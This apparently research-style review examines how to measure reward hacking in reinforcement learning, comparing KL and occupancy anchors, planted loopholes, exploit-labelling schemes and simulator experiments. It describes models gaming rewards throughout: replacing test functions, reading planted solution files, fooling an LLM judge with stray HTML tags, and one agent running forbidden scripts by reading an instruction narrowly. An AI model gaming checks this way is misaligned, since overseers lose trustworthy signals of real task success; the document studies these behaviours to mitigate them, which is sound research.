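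### Adding loopholes to existing tasks

Roth and colleagues add loopholes to existing tasks. They put a layer of software between the agent and a text game such as Wordle or Battleship, which gives the agent a simulated file system. In some games, the file system contains a file with the solution, or source code that reveals a planted bug. In two-player games, the agent may find the opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. The software checks every action against a fixed rule and flags any use of a planted loophole.

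They tested 12 finished models on 21 games and did no reinforcement learning. Averaged over the four kinds of loophole, exploit rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The kind of loophole mattered more than the model. Agents exploited the bugs in 34.8% of trials but edited the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. Each trial was a series of three games and counted as an exploit if the agent used the loophole in any of them, so these figures are higher than rates per game would be.

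Many of these starting rates are too high for an anchoring experiment, but the exploit can be made harder. The solution file has six levels of concealment. At the easiest level, the prompt gives the file's location, and at the hardest, the file is encrypted and the key is in another folder. An experimenter could use these levels to vary how rare the exploit is under the reference policy without changing the game, and compare each anchored run with an unanchored run at the same level.

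Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small grid-based games for testing reinforcement learning agents. In some of the games, the agent receives a deliberately flawed reward while a second, hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race where the designers wanted completed laps, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly.

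Gaming the reward was common before any training, so these tasks do not meet the requirement of a low starting rate. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the visible reward, while the hidden reward stayed level or fell. The gap between the two rewards indicates a problem, but it does not measure how often the models exploit the loophole. In one game, a supervisor is present in only some episodes, and the designers want the agent to avoid a short, hazardous path in all of them. All the models preferred that path whether or not the supervisor was there, so although the hidden reward fell, there was little sign that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

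### Testing skill with the loophole closed

In some of the first LeetCode runs, correct programs that also replaced the tests became less common late in training, and programs that only replaced the tests became more common. To measure how much skill remained, the researchers gave the trained policies problems with the loophole disabled and counted the programs that passed all the real tests.

A policy can score low in this loophole-closed evaluation because it has lost ability or because it still replaces the tests out of habit. If most failures contain a replacement, the experimenter could test the policy again with a prompt that doesn't mention the test function, since that mention may trigger the habit.

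Skill can be compared fairly by testing every policy on the same problems with the loophole closed. Leaving the loophole open and scoring only the outputs that do not exploit it can bias the comparison, because agents may exploit most in the games they find hardest. Roth and colleagues report a measure of this kind, the win rate in games without an exploit. Suppose an agent playing honestly wins 90% of easy games and 30% of hard ones, for a true win rate of 60% over equal numbers of each. If it exploits the loophole in half of the hard games, the remaining games are mostly easy, and its measured win rate is 70%. An anchor that stopped the exploits would lower the measured rate to 60% and appear to have reduced the agent's skill.

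### Errors in labelling exploits

Wong et al. and Deng et al. treat some of the same outputs differently. Deng et al. first check whether a replacement test function is harmful, meaning that it accepts a placeholder program that just returns zero, rejects the known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests.

| Output | Wong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no replacement | Correct | Correct |
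| Correct, harmless replacement | Correct, with attempted exploit | Correct |
| Correct, harmful replacement | Correct, with attempted exploit | Exploit |
| Wrong, but passes its own replacement | Exploit | Exploit |
| Wrong, fails its own harmful replacement | Attempted exploit | Exploit |
| Wrong, fails its own harmless replacement | Attempted exploit | Other |
| Wrong, no replacement | Incorrect | Other |

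In the first LeetCode runs, choosing between the narrow and broad counts could move the exploit rate from 79% to as much as 93%. The narrow count measures how much reward the policy gained without solving the problem, and the broad count measures how often it tampered. If an anchor only preserves skill, more of the tampering programs will be correct, so the narrow count will fall while the broad count stays the same. Reporting every category lets readers see this.

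Failed exploit attempts should also be counted separately. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained models that could rewrite the code that evaluates their programs. The models first tried to rewrite it and failed, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later succeeded in rewriting it. Counting only successes would miss the first stage, and a short run might end during the honest one. In the first LeetCode experiments, the researchers also tried removing every successful exploit from the training updates. Exploit attempts kept increasing, and the exploit rate on test problems rose to 0.9%.

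Some apparent exploits may come from following a confusing instruction. This could be true of the second loophole in SimHack, because its prompt asks for the "most minimalist" code and says that the code should pass the examples shown. Hard-coding the expected answers is arguably a fair response, even though the prompt also mentions correctness. For this loophole, Deng and colleagues count a program as an exploit only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. This rule excludes genuine attempts with a few bugs, but it also misses a hard-coded answer that happens to pass one extra test.

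Changing the prompt can show how much confusion contributes to exploitation. When the LeetCode prompt explained that the test function raises an error if a test fails, the policy still learned the exploit, but its rate was about 21% in a single run. Telling one model in the boat race to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, so much of its earlier failure came from not knowing the goal. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the file-system method to 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 34.5% of them under one prompt, but none when the prompt told it not to read the folder containing the planted files. Another model, GLM-5.2, had run the scripts in that folder and reasoned that the instruction forbade only reading them, which a rule that flags only reading would miss.

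An agent can trigger a detection rule without meaning to cheat. Roth and colleagues point out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak agent may hit a planted bug by accident. Apparently safe results can also be accidental. In a gridworld about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

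The original task may also contain loopholes that nobody planted. Roth and colleagues assume that it has none and warn against using their method on complex environments with existing bugs. Zhang's study of false positives in code training examined such loopholes by comparing training on the original tests with training on stricter ones, using the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. This design allows researchers to compare training with and without a natural loophole, but it doesn't show whether a wrong program was a deliberate shortcut or an honest mistake.

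Counting every false pass as an exploit can make an anchor appear to suppress exploitation when it only preserved skill. Suppose neither an anchored nor an unanchored policy ever cheats, but lenient tests accept buggy programs from both. If the unanchored policy has lost skill, accepted buggy programs might make up 10% of its outputs, compared with 4% for the anchored policy.

### A comparison run that does exploit

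EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models learned to exploit loopholes very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group wrote roughly 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a checker it can fool, and a secure checker shows whether the program really works. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts per problem.

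In one run, the difference between the two checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and much of that difference came from genuine attempts that had bugs. If the researchers had added a KL penalty and found few exploits, they would not have learned whether the penalty suppresses exploits, because there were few to suppress. Only a run with the same settings but no penalty can show that the exploit rate would otherwise have been high.

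EleutherAI suspected that when Qwen3 models learn to exploit one problem, they do not readily exploit others. After supervised training on examples of 13 exploit types, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 13 unfamiliar types less than 5% of the time when not asked to. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, did so about 25% of the time. The model family can't fully explain the low rate, though, because Qwen3-4B learned to replace the LeetCode tests in every run on the standard problems. A single exploit worked on all of those problems, so the policy didn't have to find a new one for each type. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the UK AI Security Institute also obtained consistent exploitation by training GPT-OSS and Olmo-3 models.

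*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a suitable comparison for a different KL penalty, which applies to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt but not to its responses. Exploit rates stayed under 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. Comparison with the standard runs makes the low rates informative, but it doesn't show whether the penalty worked by preserving skill.

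The unanchored runs also determine how many repetitions an experiment needs. On the easier LeetCode problems, exploits never became dominant in 40% of unanchored runs. If an anchor had no effect there, there would still be a 6% chance that exploits never became dominant in any of three anchored runs. With ten runs, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

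## Crossing the anchor with the loophole

Experimenters can switch a planted loophole on and off, just as they can the anchor. If they train a policy under all four combinations, they can measure how much the anchor helps without the loophole and subtract that from how much it helps with the loophole present. One published experiment, on school mathematics, happens to include all four. In its larger model, the anchor seems to have helped almost entirely by countering a faulty reward. The result for the smaller model is much less clear.

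### The four combinations

The interaction contrast is the anchor's effect on the true reward with the loophole open, minus its effect with the loophole closed:

contrast = (open, anchored − open, unanchored) − (closed, anchored − closed, unanchored)

When the loophole is closed, the exploit earns no reward, so an anchor cannot help by suppressing it. Any benefit must come from something else, such as retained skill or steadier training. When the loophole is open, the anchor can help in those same ways and also by suppressing the exploit, so only the benefit beyond that seen with the loophole closed can be attributed to suppression.

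Each combination also rules something out:

- **Closed, unanchored.** If this policy is at least as good as the reference policy, training has not cost it the tested skill, and the anchor has little to preserve.
- **Closed, anchored.** If this policy is worse than the unanchored one, the anchor is holding back learning.
- **Open, unanchored.** If this policy does as well as it would with the loophole closed, there is no harmful exploit to suppress.
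- **Open, anchored.** If this policy still does badly, the anchor has not solved the problem, even if exploits have become rare.

The contrast also measures how much the anchor reduces the performance lost to the loophole, so it makes sense to run the two unanchored combinations first. Zhang did this for code training, with five runs on lenient tests and five on stricter ones. The policies trained on the stricter tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points. An anchor could hardly have produced a large contrast there, because the loophole reduced performance so little.

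The subtraction assumes that the anchor's other effects are equally large whether the loophole is open or closed. The invented figures below illustrate a case where this assumption fails. Each is the percentage of faulty programs that a policy repaired.

| What the anchor does | Closed, without → with anchor | Open, without → with anchor | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the exploit, no effect on skill | 60 → 60 | 45 → 60 | +15 |
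| Preserves skill, exploit rate stays at 25% | 45 → 60 | 34 → 45 | −4 |
| Preserves skill, so honest work pays better than the exploit | 20 → 60 | 0 → 60 | +20 |

In the second case the anchor has no effect on the exploit, but the contrast is negative because the policy uses its better skills on only three-quarters of the programs. In the third, the contrast is larger than in the pure-suppression case, although the anchor only preserves skill.

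### Rule against judge on GSM8K

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In one condition, a fixed rule compared the final answer with the correct one and awarded up to 2 points. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and gave a score from 1 to 5, which the training software rescaled to 0 to 2. The rule can serve as the closed-loophole condition and the judge as the open one, with accuracy on test problems as the true reward.

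| Model | Before training | Rule, no anchor | Rule, anchor | Judge, no anchor | Judge, anchor | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 54.1 points |
| 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 11.4 points |

The contrasts come from subtracting the published accuracies. Ackermann and colleagues did not calculate them. They aimed to test gradient regularization, an alternative to the KL penalty. Gradient regularization steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward.

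For the 1.5B model, the anchor lowered accuracy by half a point under the rule and raised it by 53.6 points under the judge. Skill retention alone explains this difference poorly. Under the rule, the unanchored policy nearly doubled its starting accuracy, so it showed no overall loss of skill for an anchor to prevent. Under the judge, its accuracy fell far below the starting level. Replacing the rule with the judge lowered accuracy by 71.0 points without the anchor and 16.9 points with it.

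The 0.5B result is weaker than its contrast suggests. The anchor raised accuracy by only 3.5 points under the judge, and the other 7.9 points of the contrast come from the accuracy it lost under the rule. Those 7.9 points count as suppression only if the anchor held back learning just as much under the judge. That seems unlikely, since the unanchored policy learned much less from the judge. If the anchor instead reduced accuracy by the same proportion under both rewards, about 15%, the benefit from suppression would be 6.6 points.

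Gradient regularization produced larger contrasts than the KL penalty, at 63.1 points for the 1.5B model and 16.2 for the 0.5B model. Gradient regularization does not hold the policy near a reference, so a large contrast is not specific to anchoring. Both methods may have helped partly by making training more stable. The comparison between them is also uneven, because the runs with gradient regularization used a higher learning rate.

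### How good a loophole the judge makes

A weak judge makes random mistakes as well as exploitable ones, and an anchor might help a policy cope with either. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separated the two by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums of long decimal numbers. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
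|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered performance by at most 13.5 points, while the "python" loophole made it collapse. The 1.5B model's fall to 1.9% on GSM8K looks much more like the effect of a loophole than of noise. The 0.5B model's loss of 31.4 points is also larger than any loss the table shows from random errors, although the tasks and models are too different for this to be strong evidence.

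A better experiment would include a third reward, a rule that makes random mistakes about as often as the judge does on the reference policy's outputs. Comparing the anchor's benefit under the judge with its benefit under this noisy rule would remove most of the effect of noise. Alternatively, experimenters could replace the judge with a checker like Egashira and colleagues', whose loopholes are easy to detect and close, and could also make a loophole less reliable. Egashira and colleagues, who did not vary the anchor, found that the policies did not exploit the loophole when the checker accepted "python" only half the time.

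On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues describe unanchored policies adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags to fool the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. This is good evidence that the exploit existed, but nobody counted how often it occurred in either the anchored or the unanchored runs. The share of outputs that the judge scored highly and the rule marked wrong would give a rough upper limit on the exploit rate, because it would also include ordinary mistakes that the judge missed.

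The rule condition also had a loophole, because both conditions gave up to 3 points for format on top of the 2 for correctness. The unanchored 0.5B policy favored format over accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues regard as a kind of reward hacking. If the anchor suppressed this too, the contrast would be too small, because it subtracts that benefit along with the anchor's other effects under the rule. But the anchor lowered accuracy overall in that condition, so any such benefit must have been smaller than the anchor's harm to accuracy.

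All the anchored GSM8K runs used β = 0.05. Ackermann and colleagues took this value from their experiments with human-preference rewards and did not tune it for mathematics, though they did try two learning rates for the unanchored runs. They therefore did not pick β to make anchoring look best, but the difference between anchored and unanchored runs might change considerably with another value.

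They do not report the KL divergence that the GSM8K policies reached, so it is hard to tell whether the anchor was equally strong in both conditions. The training algorithm did not rescale rewards by their spread, so if the judge gave most responses similar scores, the KL penalty would have been larger relative to the differences in reward. A stronger anchor under the judge could then explain part of the contrast between the conditions. The GSM8K comparison also had no arm with reference resets, which periodically move the anchor to the current policy.

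Only the 0.5B model had three runs per condition. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for its 11.4-point contrast, and a 95% interval of very roughly 4 to 19. The 3.5-point gain under the judge has a standard error of 2.4, so the true gain could easily be zero. The 1.5B figures have no standard deviations and appear to come from single runs. Ordinary variation of a few points could not produce a 54.1-point contrast, but repeated runs can differ by far more than a few points when one collapses, as happened in *Wrong the Same Way*.

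Estimating an interaction also takes four times as many runs as estimating a simple comparison with the same precision. The interaction estimate combines noise from four averages instead of two, so each condition needs twice as many runs, and there are twice as many conditions.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose an anchor raises accuracy from 90% to 96% with the loophole closed, and from 40% to 55% with it open. In percentage points, the anchor helps more with the loophole open, and the contrast is +9. But the anchor multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 with the loophole closed (from 9:1 to 24:1) and by only 1.8 with it open, so the contrast in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) is −0.37.

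The sign changes because the policy with the closed loophole had only 10 points left to gain. As *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains for medical treatments, a constant effect in log-odds changes the probability a lot near 50% and only a little near the extremes. Statisticians distinguish this compression from a real change in the effect, and *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls an interaction in probabilities "mechanical" when it arises only from the compression. An anchor that only preserved skill could produce a mechanical interaction if the policy with the closed loophole was already close to perfect.

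Other scales have the same problem. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulated example in which an interaction disappears after taking the logarithm of the outcome. The −4 contrast in the invented table would also disappear. The anchor multiplied the number of repaired programs by 1.33 whether the loophole was open or closed, so the two differences in logarithms are equal.

According to *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), no transformation of the outcome can remove an interaction in which the average effect reverses direction. The safest evidence of an interaction is therefore that the anchor lowers the true reward with the loophole closed and raises it with the loophole open. Both GSM8K models show this pattern, but neither result is secure, because the 1.5B model lost only half a point under the rule and the 0.5B model's gain under the judge was within the noise.

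The GSM8K contrasts stay positive on the log-odds scale, at 4.19 for the 1.5B model and 0.52 for the 0.5B model. The 1.5B contrast depends heavily on the 1.9% accuracy. If that accuracy had been 0.5%, the contrast would have grown by only 1.4 percentage points, but the log-odds contrast would have risen to 5.5.

Log-odds suit comparisons between exploits and correct answers to the same prompt, because the formula for the best anchored policy is simplest in log-odds. Moya and colleagues use them for a similar reason in their equations for training. Accuracy averaged over many prompts follows no such formula, and percentage points better reflect how useful the policy is. Experimenters should publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the contrast on either scale. They should also choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, to keep the accuracies away from 0% and 100%.

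### The path through skill

The crossed design cannot show whether the anchor suppresses the exploit directly or reduces exploitation by preserving the policy's skills. The third case in the invented table is an early exit that falsely passes the tests half the time. The unanchored policy forgets so much that the exit yields more reward than attempting real repairs, so it repairs nothing, while the anchored policy never uses the exit. Any other method that preserved skill equally well, such as pretraining replay, would produce the same 20-point contrast.

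This explanation fits the 1.5B GSM8K result less well, since the policy did not get worse under the rule. The policy would have to lose skill only when the judge supplied the reward, which is possible because exploiting a reward can itself reduce a skill. Egashira and colleagues gave each trained policy 16 attempts at every test problem. The Qwen policy trained with the "python" loophole solved only 4.0% of problems at least once, compared with 86.2% before training. It had learned to write something like Python code and then give an arbitrary number. The policy trained with the "Certainly" loophole solved 90.0% at least once, so it could still do the arithmetic. However, it was right on a single attempt less often than a policy trained with the perfect checker. An anchor could stop the decline in the "python" case either by keeping the exploit rare or by protecting the arithmetic skill.

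Skill can affect an exploit even when honest solutions and exploits pay the same. *Wrong the Same Way* derives how this works when many prompts share a wrong answer. Training compares each output's reward with the policy's current pass rate on that prompt, meaning the share of outputs that the checker accepts. Prompts that accept the wrong answer make it more likely everywhere, and prompts that reject it make it less likely. In the simplest case, the log-odds of the wrong answer against the correct one change at a rate roughly proportional to:

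u − V

Here u is the fraction of prompts that accept the wrong answer and V is the pass rate. A wrong answer accepted on 60% of prompts would become more common in a policy with a 40% pass rate and less common in one with an 80% pass rate.

An anchor that preserves skill keeps V high, which indirectly works against the exploit. An anchor that slows learning keeps V low for longer and gives the exploit more time to spread. The formula is only a rough guide because it covers one influence on the wrong answer, and the paper found others about as large.

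Even repeated measurements during training would not fully separate the two paths, because small early changes in skill could still affect which behaviour the policy learns.

### Other experiments that come close

*Wrong the Same Way* crosses six values of β with two loopholes, one that works on a single prompt and one that works on all of them. It is more precise than the GSM8K experiment because its exploit rates are exact and it has ten runs per condition. But every condition in this comparison has an open loophole, so it tests whether the anchor's effect depends on how many prompts the loophole works on and doesn't measure what the anchor does without a loophole.

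*HACKTRACE* (2026) describes code training with either correct or conflicting tests, and with β at 0.1 or 0.0001. The only low-KL condition, with β at 0.0001, also includes a penalty based on a probe, a small detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of reward hacking. Comparing this condition with ordinary training would therefore mix the effect of the weaker anchor with that of the probe penalty.

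Experiments that vary the anchor under one flawed reward are more common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raising β for a one-billion-parameter summarization model kept it closer to the reference but reduced exploration. Without matching runs on a sound reward, this sweep cannot show how much of any benefit depends on the reward being flawed. The same limitation applies to the prompt-only penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, which matched or improved true accuracy while keeping exploits rare. The next step would be to compare penalized and standard training with the loophole closed.

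The design should be easiest to complete where half of it already exists. Zhang's code experiment has both unanchored conditions, but the loophole there did too little damage to justify the extra runs. The LeetCode environment, in which policies learn to replace the test function, is a better candidate because its loophole does much more damage and researchers have already trained policies with it open and closed. They would still need to add strongly anchored runs in both conditions, using the same prompts throughout. In simulated environments, experimenters can close the loophole more completely by training on the true reward.

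## Scoring with a true reward hidden from training

A simulator can compute the true reward at every step, so experimenters can train one policy on a flawed proxy and another on the true reward, then score both on the true reward. If the two start from the same competent policy and only the one trained on the proxy collapses, reinforcement learning alone did not destroy its skills. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this pattern in three simulators. Ordinary KL anchoring prevented the collapse in all three, but in two it left the policy no better than before training.

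### Where the hidden reward comes from

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four test environments from existing simulators. The policy controls some of the cars on a highway, the lockdown rules in an epidemic, the insulin dose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, or the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained policies on them and scored the policies on the true reward. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable.

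The experimenters decide what counts as the true reward. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues used health risk as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy that spends more on insulin to reduce risk counts as a failure in the first study but a success in the second. Either choice makes a valid test as long as the policy never receives the true reward.

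No simulator can compute whether people would like a chatbot's answer. Experimenters can instead use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgment and train the policy on a smaller, less reliable reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in 2022. The gold model can score as many answers as the experiment needs, but it is also learned and has its own errors.

### Five environments and their proxies

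Laidlaw and colleagues used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and added a chatbot and a small grid-based game about watering tomatoes. In each environment, a base policy is the reference policy for anchoring.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short average commute | High average speed | Imitation of a standard model of human driving |
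| Pandemic | Low health, economic and political costs | The same, without the political cost | Imitation of real and hand-written lockdown strategies |
| Glucose | Low health risk | Puts the cost of insulin first | Imitation of a standard insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | Score from a 70-million-parameter reward model | 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers |
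| Tomatoes | Number of watered tomatoes | The same, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In the traffic environment, a policy-controlled car learns to stop on the on-ramp and never merge. Cars on the highway no longer slow down for it, so the average speed rises, but the cars behind it wait indefinitely. In the tomato game, the agent stands in the sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

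Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that unanchored policies would optimize the proxy well and exploit it. The experiments can therefore test remedies for exploitation, but they do not show how often training on such proxies leads to it.

### A definition relative to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

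The correlation depends on whose behavior is measured. Among human-like drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when they replaced commute time with speed in the same merging task, but they measured it on policies from their own training runs.

This definition is easy to apply because it needs no list of exploits, but it does not distinguish between causes of the loss. A policy that falls below the base policy only because it forgot a skill also meets the definition.

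### The chi-squared bound

The definition leads to a guarantee about the true reward. The guarantee uses a policy's occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares two occupancy measures. It is 1 less than the average ratio of the new policy's share to the base policy's, weighted by the new policy's share.

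Let Δ_proxy and Δ_true be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The derivation starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². When the policy changes which states and actions it visits, the average error can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

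Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy adopts rare behavior. A policy that always takes an action with a base probability of 0.001 has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a χ² of 999. The difference is largest for the heavy-tailed errors that a KL penalty fails to control. If a policy raises the chance of an extreme error from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, but χ² is about 100,000.

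The bound doesn't guarantee that training can improve the true reward. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound is at or below zero for every policy. The bound also applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

### Why similar doses can produce different patients

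An ordinary KL anchor compares the action probabilities of the base and trained policies in each state the trained policy reaches. In the glucose simulator, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Suppose 10% of the base policy's doses are slightly too low, as are 20% of the trained policy's, and each dose is chosen independently. The KL divergence is then only 0.04 nats per dose. If 45 low doses in a day push the patient's glucose out of the healthy range, the patient leaves that range on about 0.2% of days under the base policy and more than 95% of days under the trained one.

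Laidlaw and colleagues show the same kind of failure in the simulator. Their policy chose doses much like the base policy's, with a slight preference for less insulin, and left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An occupancy anchor penalizes that outcome directly, because the patient spends time in states that were rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for a broad family of divergences, an anchor on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee like the chi-squared bound.

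Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't compute occupancy measures exactly in these simulators, so they trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the training code turns this estimate into a penalty on the reward.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, anchoring actions is equivalent to anchoring occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when developers train language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools.

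### What training on the true reward rules out

They compared KL and chi-squared anchors on actions, on states, and on states and actions together. Each score below is the median true reward over five random seeds at the best anchor strength they tried. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no anchor | Proxy, action KL | Proxy, best occupancy anchor | True reward, no anchor |
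|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as action anchor | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, unanchored training on the proxy made the true reward fall from −72.6 to −599.0, while unanchored training on the true reward raised it to −43.4. This comparison is informative about forgetting because Laidlaw and colleagues started the traffic, pandemic and glucose policies from the base policy, so they had something to forget. Training on the true reward improved on the base policy in all three simulators, so the collapse was not a general effect of reinforcement learning at these settings. The tomato agent appears to have started from scratch, so it had little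 to forget.

The exploit itself could still have caused forgetting, since a car that waits on the on-ramp stops practicing merges. Experimenters could check by continuing to train the collapsed policies on the true reward. If these policies relearned the task much faster than new ones, much of the skill had probably survived.

No anchored policy was trained on the true reward, so the results do not give a full interaction contrast. In glucose, however, the action KL anchor raised the true reward by 525.6 thousand when the policy was trained on the proxy. An anchor could hardly have helped that much in training on the true reward, because the unanchored policy already scored well above the base policy there.

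In the glucose experiments, training on the true reward improved on the base policy. The best occupancy anchor achieved 86% of that improvement, and the action KL anchor achieved none of it. This difference is hard to see if the anchors are judged only by how much of the collapse they prevent. By that measure, the action KL anchor closed 95% of the gap between the unanchored proxy run and the run on the true reward, and the best occupancy anchor closed 99%. An anchor that only returns a policy to its starting level has prevented useful learning along with the exploit.

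In the glucose environment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of the action KL anchor, and the median true reward never beat the base policy's, so poor tuning does not explain the anchor's failure. Weak anchors allowed large losses, such as a true reward of −270.0 at a coefficient of 0.003. A KL anchor on state-action occupancy reached −48.9, close to the chi-squared anchor's −47.6, so in glucose the choice between anchoring actions and anchoring occupancy mattered far more than the choice of divergence.

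Ordinary KL anchoring worked better in traffic, where it achieved 70% of the improvement from training on the true reward. This is good evidence that a KL anchor can suppress an exploit and still let the policy learn, because the policy started from the base policy and did not collapse under the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the action KL anchor brought almost no improvement, and even the best occupancy anchor achieved only 21%.

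An anchored policy can score higher on the true reward than a policy trained on that reward. In the tomato game, the best anchored policy scored 9.17, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54. The base policy had learned from the true reward, so the anchor supplied information that the proxy lacked.

The medians can also hide failed runs. In the traffic environment, one anchor, a KL penalty on states alone, had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, which suggests that one of its five runs collapsed.

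Measuring exploits directly would strengthen these comparisons. In the traffic and tomato environments, experimenters could easily record how long cars stand still on the on-ramp and how long the agent stays in the sprinkler. Exploits are harder to measure in the glucose environment, because giving too little insulin is a matter of degree.

### Exploiting the gold model

Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a chatbot on its true reward, because they found that a policy could also exploit the gold model with enough optimization. The chatbot results therefore lack the comparison that provides evidence against forgetting in the simulator results. The unanchored chatbot's fall from 16.37 to 9.16 could come from exploiting the small reward model, losing fluency or both.

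A gold model can also miss problems in an anchored policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's. With the best KL anchor, the median chatbot won 51.5% of the comparisons, but one of the five won only 11.9%. The gold scores for that setting had a standard deviation of only 0.27, so no run can have scored much below 16, which is close to the base policy's score. GPT-4o-mini apparently rated that one chatbot lower than the gold model did. With the chi-squared anchor, all five chatbots won between 52% and 54%.

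### Choosing the anchor's strength

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the policies without the true reward but used it to choose the strength of each anchor. Developers who have only a proxy cannot do this, and the choice strongly affects the results. In the glucose environment, the chi-squared anchor on states and actions scored about −47.5 at a coefficient of 0.01, but −93.3 at 0.0025 and −113.3 at 0.05, both worse than the base policy. The result at 0.05 is odd because a strong anchor should hold the policy near the base policy. Errors in the discriminator's estimates may explain this result, but it still counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

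Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose a way to choose the strength without the true reward. They consider every possible reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain over the base policy is:

r · Δ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Δ_proxy²)

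This guarantee is somewhat stronger than the earlier one. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.375.

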